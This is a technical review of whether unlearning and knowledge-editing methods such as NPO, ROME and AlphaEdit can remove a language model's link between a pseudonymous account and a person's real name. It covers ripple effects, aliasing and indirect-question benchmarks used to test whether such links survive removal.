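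Even the model that was never trained on data about these people gave a few correct details, because some usernames, such as einar.svedberg, can be guessed from a person's name. Unlearning cannot prevent such guesses. Famous pen names may also be difficult to unlearn, because *ShadowBench* (2026) finds that models often reconstruct a popular person's name in their reasoning trace after unlearning.

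Only Liu and colleagues tested aliases. They deleted people from Llama 2 7B, then repeated the questions for nine of them using another name. Name-swapping scored 84% for forgetting with the original names and 89% with the aliases, and most other methods did about equally well on both. This is weak evidence because the test covered only nine people. Their example of an alias, Pepe Batlle for José Batlle y Ordóñez, also shares a surname with the original, and some of the aliases appeared in the training texts. The test shows that deleting a person can also affect a model's answers under a similar name. Tollvane would need to avoid this side effect because she wants the facts under each name to survive.

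### Disclosing a secret link

Tollvane would have to put her secret in writing to make the request, and most of these methods would then require the developer to copy it into a training file, worded dozens of ways for good coverage. Choi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to write forget questions, so a developer who copied their procedure would also have to give the secret to that model. The developer might want to keep the file for reuse, because the next model trained on the articles and posts could infer the link again.

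Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, divide the risk to a person at time t into two parts,

R(t) = R_data(t) + R_model(t),

where R_data is the risk from stored data and R_model the extra risk from the trained model. The total risk accumulates over time, and they note that organisations often collect deletion requests and process them in batches, which can take months. Most deletion requests concern data that the organisation already had, whereas Tollvane's adds a new record, so it makes her safer only if R_model falls by more than R_data rises.

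Newatia and colleagues propose a method, RELOAD, that allows an organisation to delete data immediately and unlearn it later. At the end of training, the developer saves the gradient of the penalty for the whole dataset. Gradients add up, so the developer can recover the one for the deleted data by subtraction:

∇L(forget) = ∇L(all data) − ∇L(retain).

The developer takes one step of gradient ascent using the difference between the whole dataset and the retain set, resets the weights most closely tied to the deleted data, and trains briefly on the retain set. This could help if a moderator's post had stated the link, since the developer could delete that post immediately. It would not help with an inferred link, because Tollvane wants to keep both the articles and the posts. The retain set is then the whole dataset, so the difference is zero.

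A model can also reveal the link after unlearning. Suppose gradient ascent makes "Ruth Tollvane" a thousand times less likely than any other hydrologist as an answer to "Who is oxbow_ledger?" Anyone who can read the model's probabilities could identify her by her unusually low one. NPO makes such an extreme drop less likely, and name-swapping aims to make her name as likely as a stranger's.

Tollvane could try to hide the link in a longer list by asking the developer to remove any connection between oxbow_ledger and 100 named hydrologists, including herself. But the model would never have learned 99 of those connections, and Kim and colleagues found that trying to remove facts a model never learned is harmful. In their TOFU experiment, adding an equal number of such facts to the forget set cut the average probability of correct answers about other authors to 0.41 after 60 steps, compared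 with 0.66 without them. They explain that the gradient for a fact the model never learned has nothing specific to remove, so it overlaps with the gradients for everything else. They also tested three automatically generated forget sets in which 54%, 68% and 91% of the facts were new to the model, and these raised the penalty on retained data by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53 respectively. The sets differed in other ways too, but a list with 99% decoys would probably do considerable harm to the model's other knowledge.

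She could reveal less by writing to the developer from her forum account and asking that the model not connect the account to anyone. That would prove she controls oxbow_ledger without giving her name. The developer would then have to find out which name the model links to the account. Kim and colleagues' method does something similar for all of a model's claims about a person. It starts with only a name, questions the model about it, follows up on the answers and keeps the claims that the model repeats consistently, even if they are false. Keeping false claims would be useful if the model had linked the pseudonym to the wrong hydrologist. If the model had linked it to the right one, Tollvane's name would still end up in the forget set, although software could handle the whole process without showing her name to an employee.

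A variant of name-swapping could keep her name out of the data. Liu and colleagues trained one version on invented biographies that contained no true facts about the targets. On a scale where the best method scores 100 for forgetting, this version scored 96 when they removed two people and 84 when they removed 100, compared with 98 and 88 for the version trained on real Wikipedia pages. A developer could similarly write invented introductions to oxbow_ledger and train the model to continue them as it would for an unfamiliar username. This might stop the model from giving her name when prompted with the pseudonym, but it would do little to stop it from giving the pseudonym when prompted with her name. The developer would also need retain examples to protect the facts from the real posts.

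Most other objectives perform poorly without real data. Tan and colleagues ran seven methods on the same synthetic prompts about TOFU authors and measured how closely the model's answers still matched the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. NPO scored 0.75, compared with 0.25 when run on the real forget set. Geometric Unlearning scored 0.06, but it suppresses everything about a name.

If the model's weights are public, Tollvane could also run any of these methods on her own computer and tell nobody, but this would change only her copy. To change the developer's copy, she would have to send in her update, and the developer could work out the link by checking which username and name the update affects most. The developer would also have good reason to refuse updates from strangers, since a malicious one could damage the model. She can delete her posts with the forum's tools without explaining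 why, but this would protect her only against models trained later, and she would lose the posts she wanted to keep.

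## Knowledge editing and its ripple effects

Unlearning makes an answer less likely, usually without specifying what the model should produce instead, whereas knowledge editing specifies the replacement. To edit the link between Ruth Tollvane and her pseudonym, a developer would change the model's answer to "Who is oxbow_ledger?" from her name to another one, or to "unknown."

### How a rank-one edit works

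*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The paper's causal tracing experiments suggested that MLPs in the middle layers help the model recall facts, and ROME changes the weights of one of these MLPs.

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first produces a list, k, of how strongly each neuron responds to a token. The second, W, turns k into the MLP's output, Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values. At the last token of "oxbow_ledger," k is the key for the account, and Wk is the value, which carries information about the account.

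To make an edit, the developer first finds the key, k*. They run the name through the model after each of 50 short random openings and average the lists of numbers at the name's last token.

Next, the developer searches for a new value v*, an MLP output at the end of the name that would make the model complete "oxbow_ledger is the pseudonym of" with the new answer. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "oxbow_ledger is a", to preserve the subject's general character. This penalty could backfire when the edit targets an identity link. If the model continues the phrase with "hydrologist at Harrowmere", the penalty protects a fact that came from Tollvane's articles.

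The last step changes W so that k* produces v* while the other stored pairs change as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ reduces the weight of patterns that many keys share. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row. On 10,000 test facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit.

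The same formula gives the effect on any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*.

The value of s is 1 for the edited name and should be close to 0 for an unrelated name. If s were 0.3 for "Ruth Tollvane", that name would receive 30% of the change made for oxbow_ledger, whether or not the developer wanted that.

Later methods mostly try to make many edits without damaging the model. MEMIT spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the changes to directions that should not affect other stored knowledge. GRACE and WISE put the new answers in a separate memory, so the original weights can still contain the old ones. *ALOE* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-8B, ROME succeeded with reworded questions but scored 0.20 or less for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. Its own method scored at least 0.98 on that measure and 0.95 for the edits themselves, across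 three models and three benchmarks.

Removing a link may take several edits to one name. This is awkward for ROME because its key depends on the name, not the question, so a single value has to contain every new answer about oxbow_ledger. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) addresses repeated edits to one subject and gives an example in which MEMIT-Merge, an earlier method for such edits, fails when the question comes with a specific instruction. The paper's own method worked best for short and medium-length series of edits.

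### Which answers should change

Suppose the developer replaces Tollvane with Colin Marrable, a hydrologist at Pellbrook Water who is also invented. The table shows what a model should answer after a perfect edit of each kind.

| Question | Before | After an edit to "unknown" | After an edit to "Colin Marrable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is oxbow_ledger? | Ruth Tollvane | Unknown | Colin Marrable |
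| What username does Ruth Tollvane post under? | oxbow_ledger | Unknown | Unknown |
| Where does oxbow_ledger work? | Harrowmere | Unknown | Pellbrook Water |
| Who at Harrowmere criticises flood warnings online? | Ruth Tollvane | Unknown | Unknown |
| What does Colin Marrable complain about? | Unknown | Unknown | Flood warnings |
| Where does Ruth Tollvane work? | Harrowmere | Harrowmere | Harrowmere |
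| What does oxbow_ledger complain about? | Flood warnings | Flood warnings | Flood warnings |
| Who was George Eliot? | Mary Ann Evans | Mary Ann Evans | Mary Ann Evans |

The edit to Marrable protects Tollvane by linking the posts to someone else. The more thorough the edit, the more it harms Marrable, because a thorough edit attaches all 40 facts from the posts to his name. His employer might believe them, and he would have no idea where the story came from. An invented name would be safer, though a real person may turn out to have it. "Unknown" implicates nobody and matches what a stranger could learn from the forum.

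Replacing Tollvane with "unknown" is also the smaller edit. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use "severity" for the number of other facts that an edit ought to change. Replacing Tollvane with "unknown" means deleting up to 65 carried-over facts. If the model has 25 facts about Marrable, replacing Tollvane with Marrable means deleting those 65 and adding another 65.

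### Does an edit under one name hold under another?

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure whether related answers change as they should. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They then test six criteria:

- **Logical generalisation:** Carminowe's sibling should now be Prince.
- **Compositionality I:** The profession of Prince's sibling should now be Carminowe's profession.
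- **Compositionality II:** The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change too, because Prince founded it.
- **Subject aliasing:** The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is another name for Prince, should change.
- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother should stay the same.

For subject aliasing, the researchers put each of the edited subject's Wikidata aliases into the same question. An edit that produces (e, r, o*), where e is the subject, r the relation and o* the new answer, should also produce (e′, r, o*) for every alias e′.

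The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, on models with up to 20 billion weights. Scores for subject aliasing were at least 86.8% in every setting, but scores for the other criteria were usually much lower. For example, ROME in GPT-2 averaged 26.5% for logical generalisation and about 38% for each kind of compositionality and for relation specificity.

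The 86.8% score for edits carrying over to aliases comes from a favourable selection of cases. The researchers counted only edits that had worked under the original name, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. If a model could not answer a question about Prince Roger Nelson before the edit, the question was excluded. The score therefore describes aliases that the model could already use. The selection also differs between models. For this reason, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which ran 100 of the edits on a different type of language model, avoids strong conclusions about related knowledge.

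The scoring was also lenient, since an answer passed if the new sibling's name appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that repeat the new answer too readily. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models output "Syria" even when asked which language he speaks. A model with this fault would do well on subject aliasing and badly on relation specificity, which is roughly the pattern in the GPT-2 results.

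An ordinary edit should also spread to the subject's aliases. Tollvane instead needs an edit that keeps the facts under each name but stops later changes under one name from spreading to the other.

The aliasing test could therefore also help check whether the link has really gone after its supposed removal. A researcher could edit a copy of the model to give oxbow_ledger an invented favourite river, then ask for Ruth Tollvane's. If the answer changes more for her than for other hydrologists, the names are probably still connected. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the link has gone, since edits often fail to spread for other reasons.

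### Questions that pass through the edited fact

Answering "Where does oxbow_ledger work?" takes two steps, from the pseudonym to the person and from the person to her employer. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) edited one or more of the facts behind questions with two to four such steps, then asked the edited models those questions. ROME edits to GPT-J worked for 88.3% of the facts when the researchers asked about them directly, but the edited model answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions correctly, compared with 40.5% before editing. Letting the edited model write out its reasoning raised its score to 19.9%.

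These failures would expose Tollvane only when the model gives the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures on RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues found that LLaMA still gave the old answer in 20.5% after a ROME edit. It declined to answer or gave a reply like "unknown" in 45%, and gave other wrong answers in the rest. RippleEdits counts "unknown" as an error, but it is the correct reply when the developer has edited the link to "unknown." Still, about one in five failures is a high rate because a single old answer can identify her.

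Repeating an edit in several layers can improve accuracy on some questions and reduce it on others. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J in one layer and then in six. The model's average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from questions in which the edited fact was the second step, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. When the edited fact was the first step, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

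The link from username to person is the first step in answering the question about oxbow_ledger's employer, but the second in answering "Who is behind the account that complained about the lost gauge?" Six copies might therefore help with a question that starts from a description but not with one that starts from the username. They also did serious damage to neighbouring facts, as the score for leaving those facts alone dropped from 76.3 to 17.0.

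The problem persists in newer models. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 311,000 edits, combines aliases with reversed and multi-step questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.8% on these harder questions before any editing, 51.4% after ROME and 55.1% after AlphaEdit. It scored 89.5% when the prompt included the new fact and worked examples. Cohen and colleagues also got their best results by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* finds that methods which retrieve the new fact from outside the weights stay reliable over many edits. A developer could keep a note that the owner of oxbow_ledger is unknown and add it to relevant prompts. An advantage over a forget set is that the note need not contain Tollvane's name, but anyone who ran the model without the note would get the original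 link.

### Why ripples are irregular

Editing one fact changes weights that may also hold another, and this overlap may have little to do with how the facts are logically related. Qin and colleagues measured it by computing each fact's gradient, the weight changes that would make its answer more likely, and taking the cosine similarity between the two gradients. Edits carried over better between facts with more similar gradients, with a correlation of up to 0.85. Facts and their negations also overlap. After the DiCaprio edit, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria." The same could happen if a developer tries to edit in the sentence "oxbow_ledger is not Ruth Tollvane," since it puts the two names side by side.

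Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found that activations predict the size of these effects better than gradients do. They measured how similar two facts' activations were at the last token of each subject, in one middle layer. Across three models and five editing methods, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with how much editing one fact disturbed the other, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradients. It also predicted effects on facts about unrelated subjects. It indicates how large a change is likely to be, but not whether the change is correct. A developer could use it before editing oxbow_ledger to find the people and usernames most at risk and add them to the retain set.

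*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) finds that moderately similar keys correlate with better propagation of an edit, but very similar keys can correlate with worse propagation when the related facts need different new answers. Tollvane's two names would be an example of the second case if the model has merged them.

A developer can also work out an edit's consequences in advance and edit those too. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules for this. *SAKE* (2025), which steers activations instead of changing weights, includes a comparison with a version of MEMIT that receives the edit and ten of its implications at once. For a link, the rule would be easy to write: if oxbow_ledger is no longer Tollvane, drop every fact that either name acquired from the other. To apply it, the developer would have to find out which of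 the 65 possible facts the model had carried over.

### When the old identity survives the edit

The closest experiment to editing an identity link uses photographs. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) edited models that process images and text to change whom they named in a picture. For instance, the edited models were meant to answer "Donald Trump" when shown a photograph of Joe Biden. Most editing methods succeeded about 99% of the time when the researchers showed the photograph and asked for the name.

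They then asked for Biden's full name without any photograph. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model LLaVA gave the new person's name in 99.1% of such cases. The unedited model already scored 26.1% on this measure, so part of the figure is an artefact of the scoring, but fine-tuning still raised it by 73 percentage points. The edit had attached the second person's name to the first person, not just to the picture.

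The old identification also often survived. Wu and colleagues showed the photograph and asked about something true only of the original person, such as their university. LLaVA gave the original person's details 92.2% of the time before editing and 92.1% after an edit with MEND. The edited model apparently still recognised Biden and had only learned to call him Trump.

If text-only editing works the same way, a model edited to replace Tollvane with Marrable could answer "Colin Marrable" when asked who oxbow_ledger is, but still answer "Harrowmere" when asked where oxbow_ledger works. It might even give Marrable's name as another name for Tollvane. The edit would pass a test with only the direct question.

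Some edits to the visual part of the model avoided the confusion over names, because questions without a picture never use that part. In LLaVA, such an edit also reduced answers based on the old identity to 51.2%. Text has no similar separation, since the model processes pseudonyms and legal names with the same weights. It is therefore uncertain whether these results apply to Tollvane's case, but the experiment shows that a changed label is poor evidence that the model has changed the identity behind it.

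### Editing towards a refusal

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as an edit whose new answer is empty. They replaced the answers to selected questions with statements such as "I don't know" and compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods. In one experiment, they targeted 40 facts about the world that Llama 2 7B had learned in its original training. The table gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer the model's replies still contained. The score was 0.82 before any change.

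| Method | Targeted questions | Reworded questions | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

AlphaEdit did better than the unlearning methods that left the model usable. ROME destroyed almost everything, but it did much better when the researchers joined five questions together and gave them one shared refusal. The ranking changed for facts the model had learned through fine-tuning, where AlphaEdit reduced the score on other facts to 0.25 and gradient difference kept it at 0.80. Tollvane's link would come from the original training, so the first ranking is more relevant.

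Li and colleagues also had the model write a refusal tailored to each question. After training on these refusals, one edited model responded with an apology for being unable to provide information about *Pride and Prejudice*, and another responded that the author was outside its knowledge. The second response is better for a secret pseudonym, because an open refusal can reveal the link.

The experiment varied the wording of the questions, but the paper reports no separate test of aliases, descriptions or reversed questions. An edit that makes the model refuse to answer "Who is oxbow_ledger?" may not make it refuse the reverse question. The developer would probably need a second edit with Tollvane's name as the subject, and more edits for the facts the model had transferred between the two identities.

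### Do edits attach to names or to people?

Critics of ROME have argued that it changes how a model handles certain words rather than what the model has learned about the things those words refer to. An early forum post, *But is it really in ROME*, pointed out that ROME's edits do not work in both directions. If edits change only how the model handles words, no edit to a username could remove an identity link, because the link concerns the person behind the name.

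*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the objection. It tested edits to facts in Llama 2 7B by rewording the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", and ROME's success rate fell from 100% to about 61%. Differences between the keys explain much of the drop. The keys for reworded subjects usually scored below 0.4 on a normalised similarity scale where the original key scores 1, and some were no closer to the original than random keys. The key for Michael Jordan, however, was very similar to the one for a passage ending in "Kobe." An edit about one basketball player could therefore fail when he is called by another name, yet affect what the model says about a different player.

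Yan and colleagues also show, under simplified assumptions, that ROME leaves the old value in place and adds a new one that outweighs it. If a name's key is too far from the edited key, the old value can still outweigh the new one.

But ROME's edits held on about 61% of the rewordings and MEMIT's on 73%, whereas an edit tied strictly to one string would have failed on nearly all of them. When Yan and colleagues added a small network that pulls different names for a subject towards the same key, ROME reached 88% on rewordings used to train the network and 75.5% on new ones. The RippleEdits scores also suggest that edits carry over to other names, even allowing for the favourable selection of aliases. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), whose method edits by steering activations, includes the same aliasing test, so researchers now expect an editor to generalise in this way.

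Edits therefore seem to attach to keys, and an edit made under one name applies to another to the extent that their keys are similar. "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia" end in the same word and appear in the same kinds of text. "oxbow_ledger" and "Ruth Tollvane" do neither, so an edit under the pseudonym would probably not affect her real name. That would preserve the public facts about her, but the model could still link her name to the username. The small network could make the keys similar enough for one edit to cover both names, but it would do so by teaching the model that they belong to the same person.

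## Indirect questions as a test of a removed link

After unlearning or editing, a developer has to find out whether the model still links Ruth Tollvane to oxbow_ledger. The obvious question, "Who is oxbow_ledger?", is a poor test because the developer has just trained the model to stop answering it. A wrong answer or a refusal is likely whether or not the link is gone.

A made-up example shows how little the direct question reveals. Suppose half of all attempts remove the link and the other half only stop the model from stating it. Every model without the link passes the direct test, and so do 95% of the models that still have it. The probability that a model still has the link after passing is then

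0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%,

barely lower than the 50% before the test. If only 30% of the models with the link would pass an indirect test, passing that one would lower the probability to 23%.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that goes beyond direct questions. It has 13,131 questions about 200 famous people, and more than half of the questions use one of nine tricks to get at information that a model should have forgotten. Two of the tricks resemble tests of a link. A "reverse query" gives information about the person and asks for the name, and "synonym manipulation" replaces names with aliases or abbreviations.

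The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about a person, then measured how much of the correct answers its replies still contained. The score fell from 76 to 13 out of 100 on ordinary questions, but only from 86 to 73 when the model had to fill in a blank in a sentence. After gradient ascent, the model scored 32 on ordinary questions and 47 on trick questions. Four types of trick question worked well, including reverse queries but not questions that used aliases.

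RWKU is still used, for example in the experiments in *Confess What You Know*, but its goal is to make a model forget a whole person, so any fact the model gives under an alias counts as a failure. Tollvane wants the model to keep what it has learned about oxbow_ledger, so a test of her link has to count some of those answers as successes.

Multi-step questions can also recover more of the removed information than simple ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports this for five unlearning methods in most of the models it covers. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* includes questions that give only an alias or a description.

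### Describing a person without a name

The questions in *ShadowBench* leave out the person's name altogether. Its creators, Maharjan and Liu, collected facts about people from Wikipedia and combined them in pairs. One fact becomes a description of "the subject," and the model has to choose another fact about the same person from four options. For example, a question may state that the subject founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000, and the correct option that the subject is the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. The model has to go from the first trait to Jeff Bezos and from him to the second:

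trait A → person → trait B.

In early versions, models could rule out options using pronouns or dates. The final version replaces the pronouns, and the wrong options describe people of the same gender and roughly the same generation. Maharjan and Liu also checked by hand that each description fits only one person.

Even without unlearning, models are less able to recognise obscure people than famous ones from indirect questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right fact about lesser-known entertainers 78% of the time when the question included the name and 62% when it didn't. For famous entertainers, the figures were 99.1% and 98.5%. A model that fails an indirect question about someone as obscure as Tollvane after unlearning may therefore have failed it before.

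Maharjan and Liu then tried to remove Elon Musk from two models, using a forget set of 300 questions and answers that mention him by name. They measured how often his name appeared in the reasoning trace when a question only described him. For N such questions,

leakage rate = (1/N) Σ 1(the trace for question i contains the person's name),

where 1( ) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The first row is the overlap between the model's answers to direct questions and the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

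| Measure | Original model | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap on direct questions | 0.311 | 0.272 | 0.282 | 0.112 |
| Right option on indirect questions | 100% | 58.4% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Leakage rate | 100% | 93.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| Right option on indirect questions about related people | 100% | 76.8% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

After NPO, the model's answers to direct questions matched the correct ones much less closely, but it still wrote Musk's name in 92.2% of its reasoning traces. It chose the right option in only 64.9% of cases, so for at least 27% of the questions it wrote his name and then chose wrongly. The model had apparently kept more of its ability to get from a description to the name than from the name to a second fact. In Tollvane's case, getting from a description to her name would be enough to expose her.

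### How far the ShadowBench results go

The original model scored 100% because Maharjan and Liu kept only questions that it had answered correctly by identifying the person, so any change to the model could only lower the score. After NPO, accuracy also fell by 24 points on questions about related people, which the model was supposed to still be able to answer. Much of the 35-point fall for Musk is therefore probably due to general damage to the model.

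Some of the remaining correct answers will be lucky guesses. If the model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses among the four options for the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/4.

An accuracy of 64.9% then corresponds to a k of about 53%. The leakage rate doesn't have this problem, because the options don't include names. But the prompt includes an instruction to suggest which real person the question describes, and to make a best guess if unsure. The rate therefore shows that the model can identify Musk when asked, not that it reveals him unprompted. The rate also includes traces that mention him only as one possibility.

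The fall in overlap on direct questions is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. NPO reduced the overlap for related people from 0.272 to 0.102, about as steep a fall as for Musk. A gentler NPO run reduced the overlap for Musk to 0.100, but the model still assigned almost the same probability to the correct answers as before. That run may have changed the form of the model's answers more than their content. In the version that Maharjan and Liu selected, the correct answers became far less probable, both for Musk and for related people.

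The test is also small. The percentages for Qwen3-8B are consistent with 77 questions about Musk, and because each fact can pair with every other fact, ten facts would be enough to produce that many. One well-remembered fact could affect many of the answers. Musk is among the most written-about people alive, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often unlearning fails in general. It does show that a model can do badly on direct questions about someone and still recognise that person from a description.

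In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, unlearning reduced the indirect scores, but mainly by damaging the model. After NPO, accuracy was 35% for Musk and 36.5% for related people.

Maharjan and Liu also tested whether writing the name helps the model answer. They took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. (63% of 50 isn't a whole number, so the figure must involve some rounding or averaging.) They regard the fall as causal evidence that the model uses the name to connect the two facts. That is plausible, but an unusual restriction on its reasoning might lower accuracy anyway, and they didn't compare it with a restriction on some other word. Accuracy also stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model often answered correctly without writing the name.

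This could matter for obscure people, whose names the model may never write. Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO experiment with famous and lesser-known people in three fields. The results for the famous group in technology are those for Musk.

| Field | Famous: right option | Famous: name in trace | Lesser-known: right option | Lesser-known: name in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
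| Sports | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Entertainment | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

The model named the famous people in at least 74% of its traces. It never named the lesser-known ones, but it still matched facts about them 60 to 90% of the time. Maharjan and Liu conclude that the model associates these people's attributes directly with one another. If the same were true for Tollvane, a model could match the eleven-month wait for a gauge with a job at Harrowmere without writing her name. A filter that searches for her name would miss this, but a colleague who saw both facts together might recognise her.

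The evidence for this second kind of leakage is weak. Maharjan and Liu give no scores from before unlearning for the lesser-known people, so the model may never have named them. They also don't give the number of questions, and scores of 90%, 60% and 62.5% could come from as few as 10, 5 and 8 questions. The model might also choose the option whose subject matter best fits the description, without having learned anything about the person. To rule that out, a tester would need a model that had never read about these people.

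### Matching two records of one person

Both facts in a ShadowBench question usually belong to one public identity. Some questions in IDUnlearn-Bench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, come closer to testing an identity link, because they ask whether two separate records belong to the same person. The benchmark has four families of test questions, with 81 questions for each of the 60 synthetic people and 4,860 in total. The researchers kept them all out of the training data.

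| Family | What the model receives | What it has to give | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | A name, face or fingerprint | An attribute, such as an address | 42 |
| Identity access | An attribute, document or picture | The person's name | 22 |
| Identity binding | Two images connected with one person | Whether they belong together | 8 |
| Identity reconstruction | Clues about attributes and relationships | A related person, or the relationship | 9 |

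Binding is the nearest existing measure of an identity link, but only some of the eight questions resemble Tollvane's case. Two compare different images of the same kind, such as two photographs of a face, which a model could match by appearance even if it had learned nothing about the person. The other six are closer to linking a pseudonym with a legal name, because they combine different kinds of evidence that may have nothing visible in common.

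Sun and colleagues taught the profiles to six models from three families and applied seven unlearning methods, some in several variants. The table shows how often the models confirmed a match at each stage in five of these experiments. "Others" are the people whose profiles the model was supposed to keep.

| Model | Method | People removed | Before learning profiles | After learning profiles | After unlearning | Others, before unlearning | Others, after unlearning |
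|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Changes language weights | 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Changes language weights | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 83% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Changes vision weights | 5 | 0% | 65% | 10% | 52% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Changes vision weights | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Gradient difference | 5 | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

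In the first experiment, attribute recall fell from 98.57% to 44.76% for the five people, but only from 100% to about 94% for the others. Results on the binding questions did not change. A tester who asked only about attributes would miss this and conclude that the method had removed much of the right information and little else.

The method seems to have made Qwen3-VL-8B less likely to confirm any match, rather than removing only the links of five particular people. Binding fell from 65% to 10% for the people to remove and from 52.27% to 5.68% for everyone else, so the others lost a slightly larger share of their matches. The method also had less effect on matches between images of the same kind, 40% of which survived, than on matches between different kinds of evidence, none of which survived.

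The most selective result comes from removing a single person from Qwen3-VL-4B. Binding fell from 100% to zero for that person and from 83% to 59% for the others, whose attribute recall fell to 69%. This result rests on only eight questions about one person, and the same method had no effect on binding when used to remove five people. The experiment is some evidence that a method can remove a binding, but it doesn't show that any method does so reliably.

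### Always answering yes

Because the binding questions show only matched pairs, a model that answers yes to everything scores 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 binding questions before it learned any profiles, and the larger LLaVA model answered yes to 90%. Sun and colleagues therefore exclude both from their conclusions about binding.

The other models' scores also need to be compared with those of their earlier versions. Qwen3-VL-4B scored zero before it learned the profiles, so its later 100% came from training. But the training could have taught it which records belong together, or made it more likely to say yes. The questions can't show which, because none of them presents records of two different people. Llama-3.2-11B's score of zero after unlearning isn't evidence that the link was removed, because the model had hardly ever confirmed a match before unlearning.

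The same comparison matters for the other families. Let b be a model's score before it learned the profiles, t its score afterwards and u its score after unlearning. The share of the learned ability that survives is roughly

(u − b) / (t − b).

Qwen3-VL-8B answered 29% of the identity reconstruction questions about the removed people before it saw any profiles, 71% after learning them, and 33% after a change to its language weights. By this formula, only about 11% of what it had learned survived, so the 33% score overstates the leakage.

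Some facts are poor evidence because many people share them. Across 15 experiments with variants of one unlearning method, the models could still give a removed person's gender every time by at least one route, but the person's ID number only 31% of the time. They answered correctly about medication in 99% of cases, largely because 41 of the 60 people take none. For Tollvane, "hydrologist" would be a similarly weak test. The lost gauge would be a better one because few people could have written about it.

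Different routes to the same fact can also give different results. When prompted with a person's name after unlearning, the smallest Qwen3-VL model still gave 25% of the attributes it had given correctly before. The figure was 55% with a face and 41% with a fingerprint. At least one of the three prompts worked for 71% of the attributes. Testing only the name would have missed most of the information that was still accessible.

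### Looking beyond the final answer

A model may also reveal information in text that a tester doesn't normally read. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that can use tools while answering a question. They invented 5,000 people, taught several models details about them and asked for facts such as someone's date of birth. They then searched six kinds of output, including the reasoning trace, the tool calls, the final answer and a summary they asked the agent to write afterwards.

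Before any unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the requested detail in its final answer for 15.2% of the questions. Counting the summary as well raised this to 68.2%. The gap is partly due to agents that broke down before finishing an answer. Among the answers that the researchers could score, 23.7% contained the detail. Even so, testing only the final answer would have missed most of what this agent could reveal.

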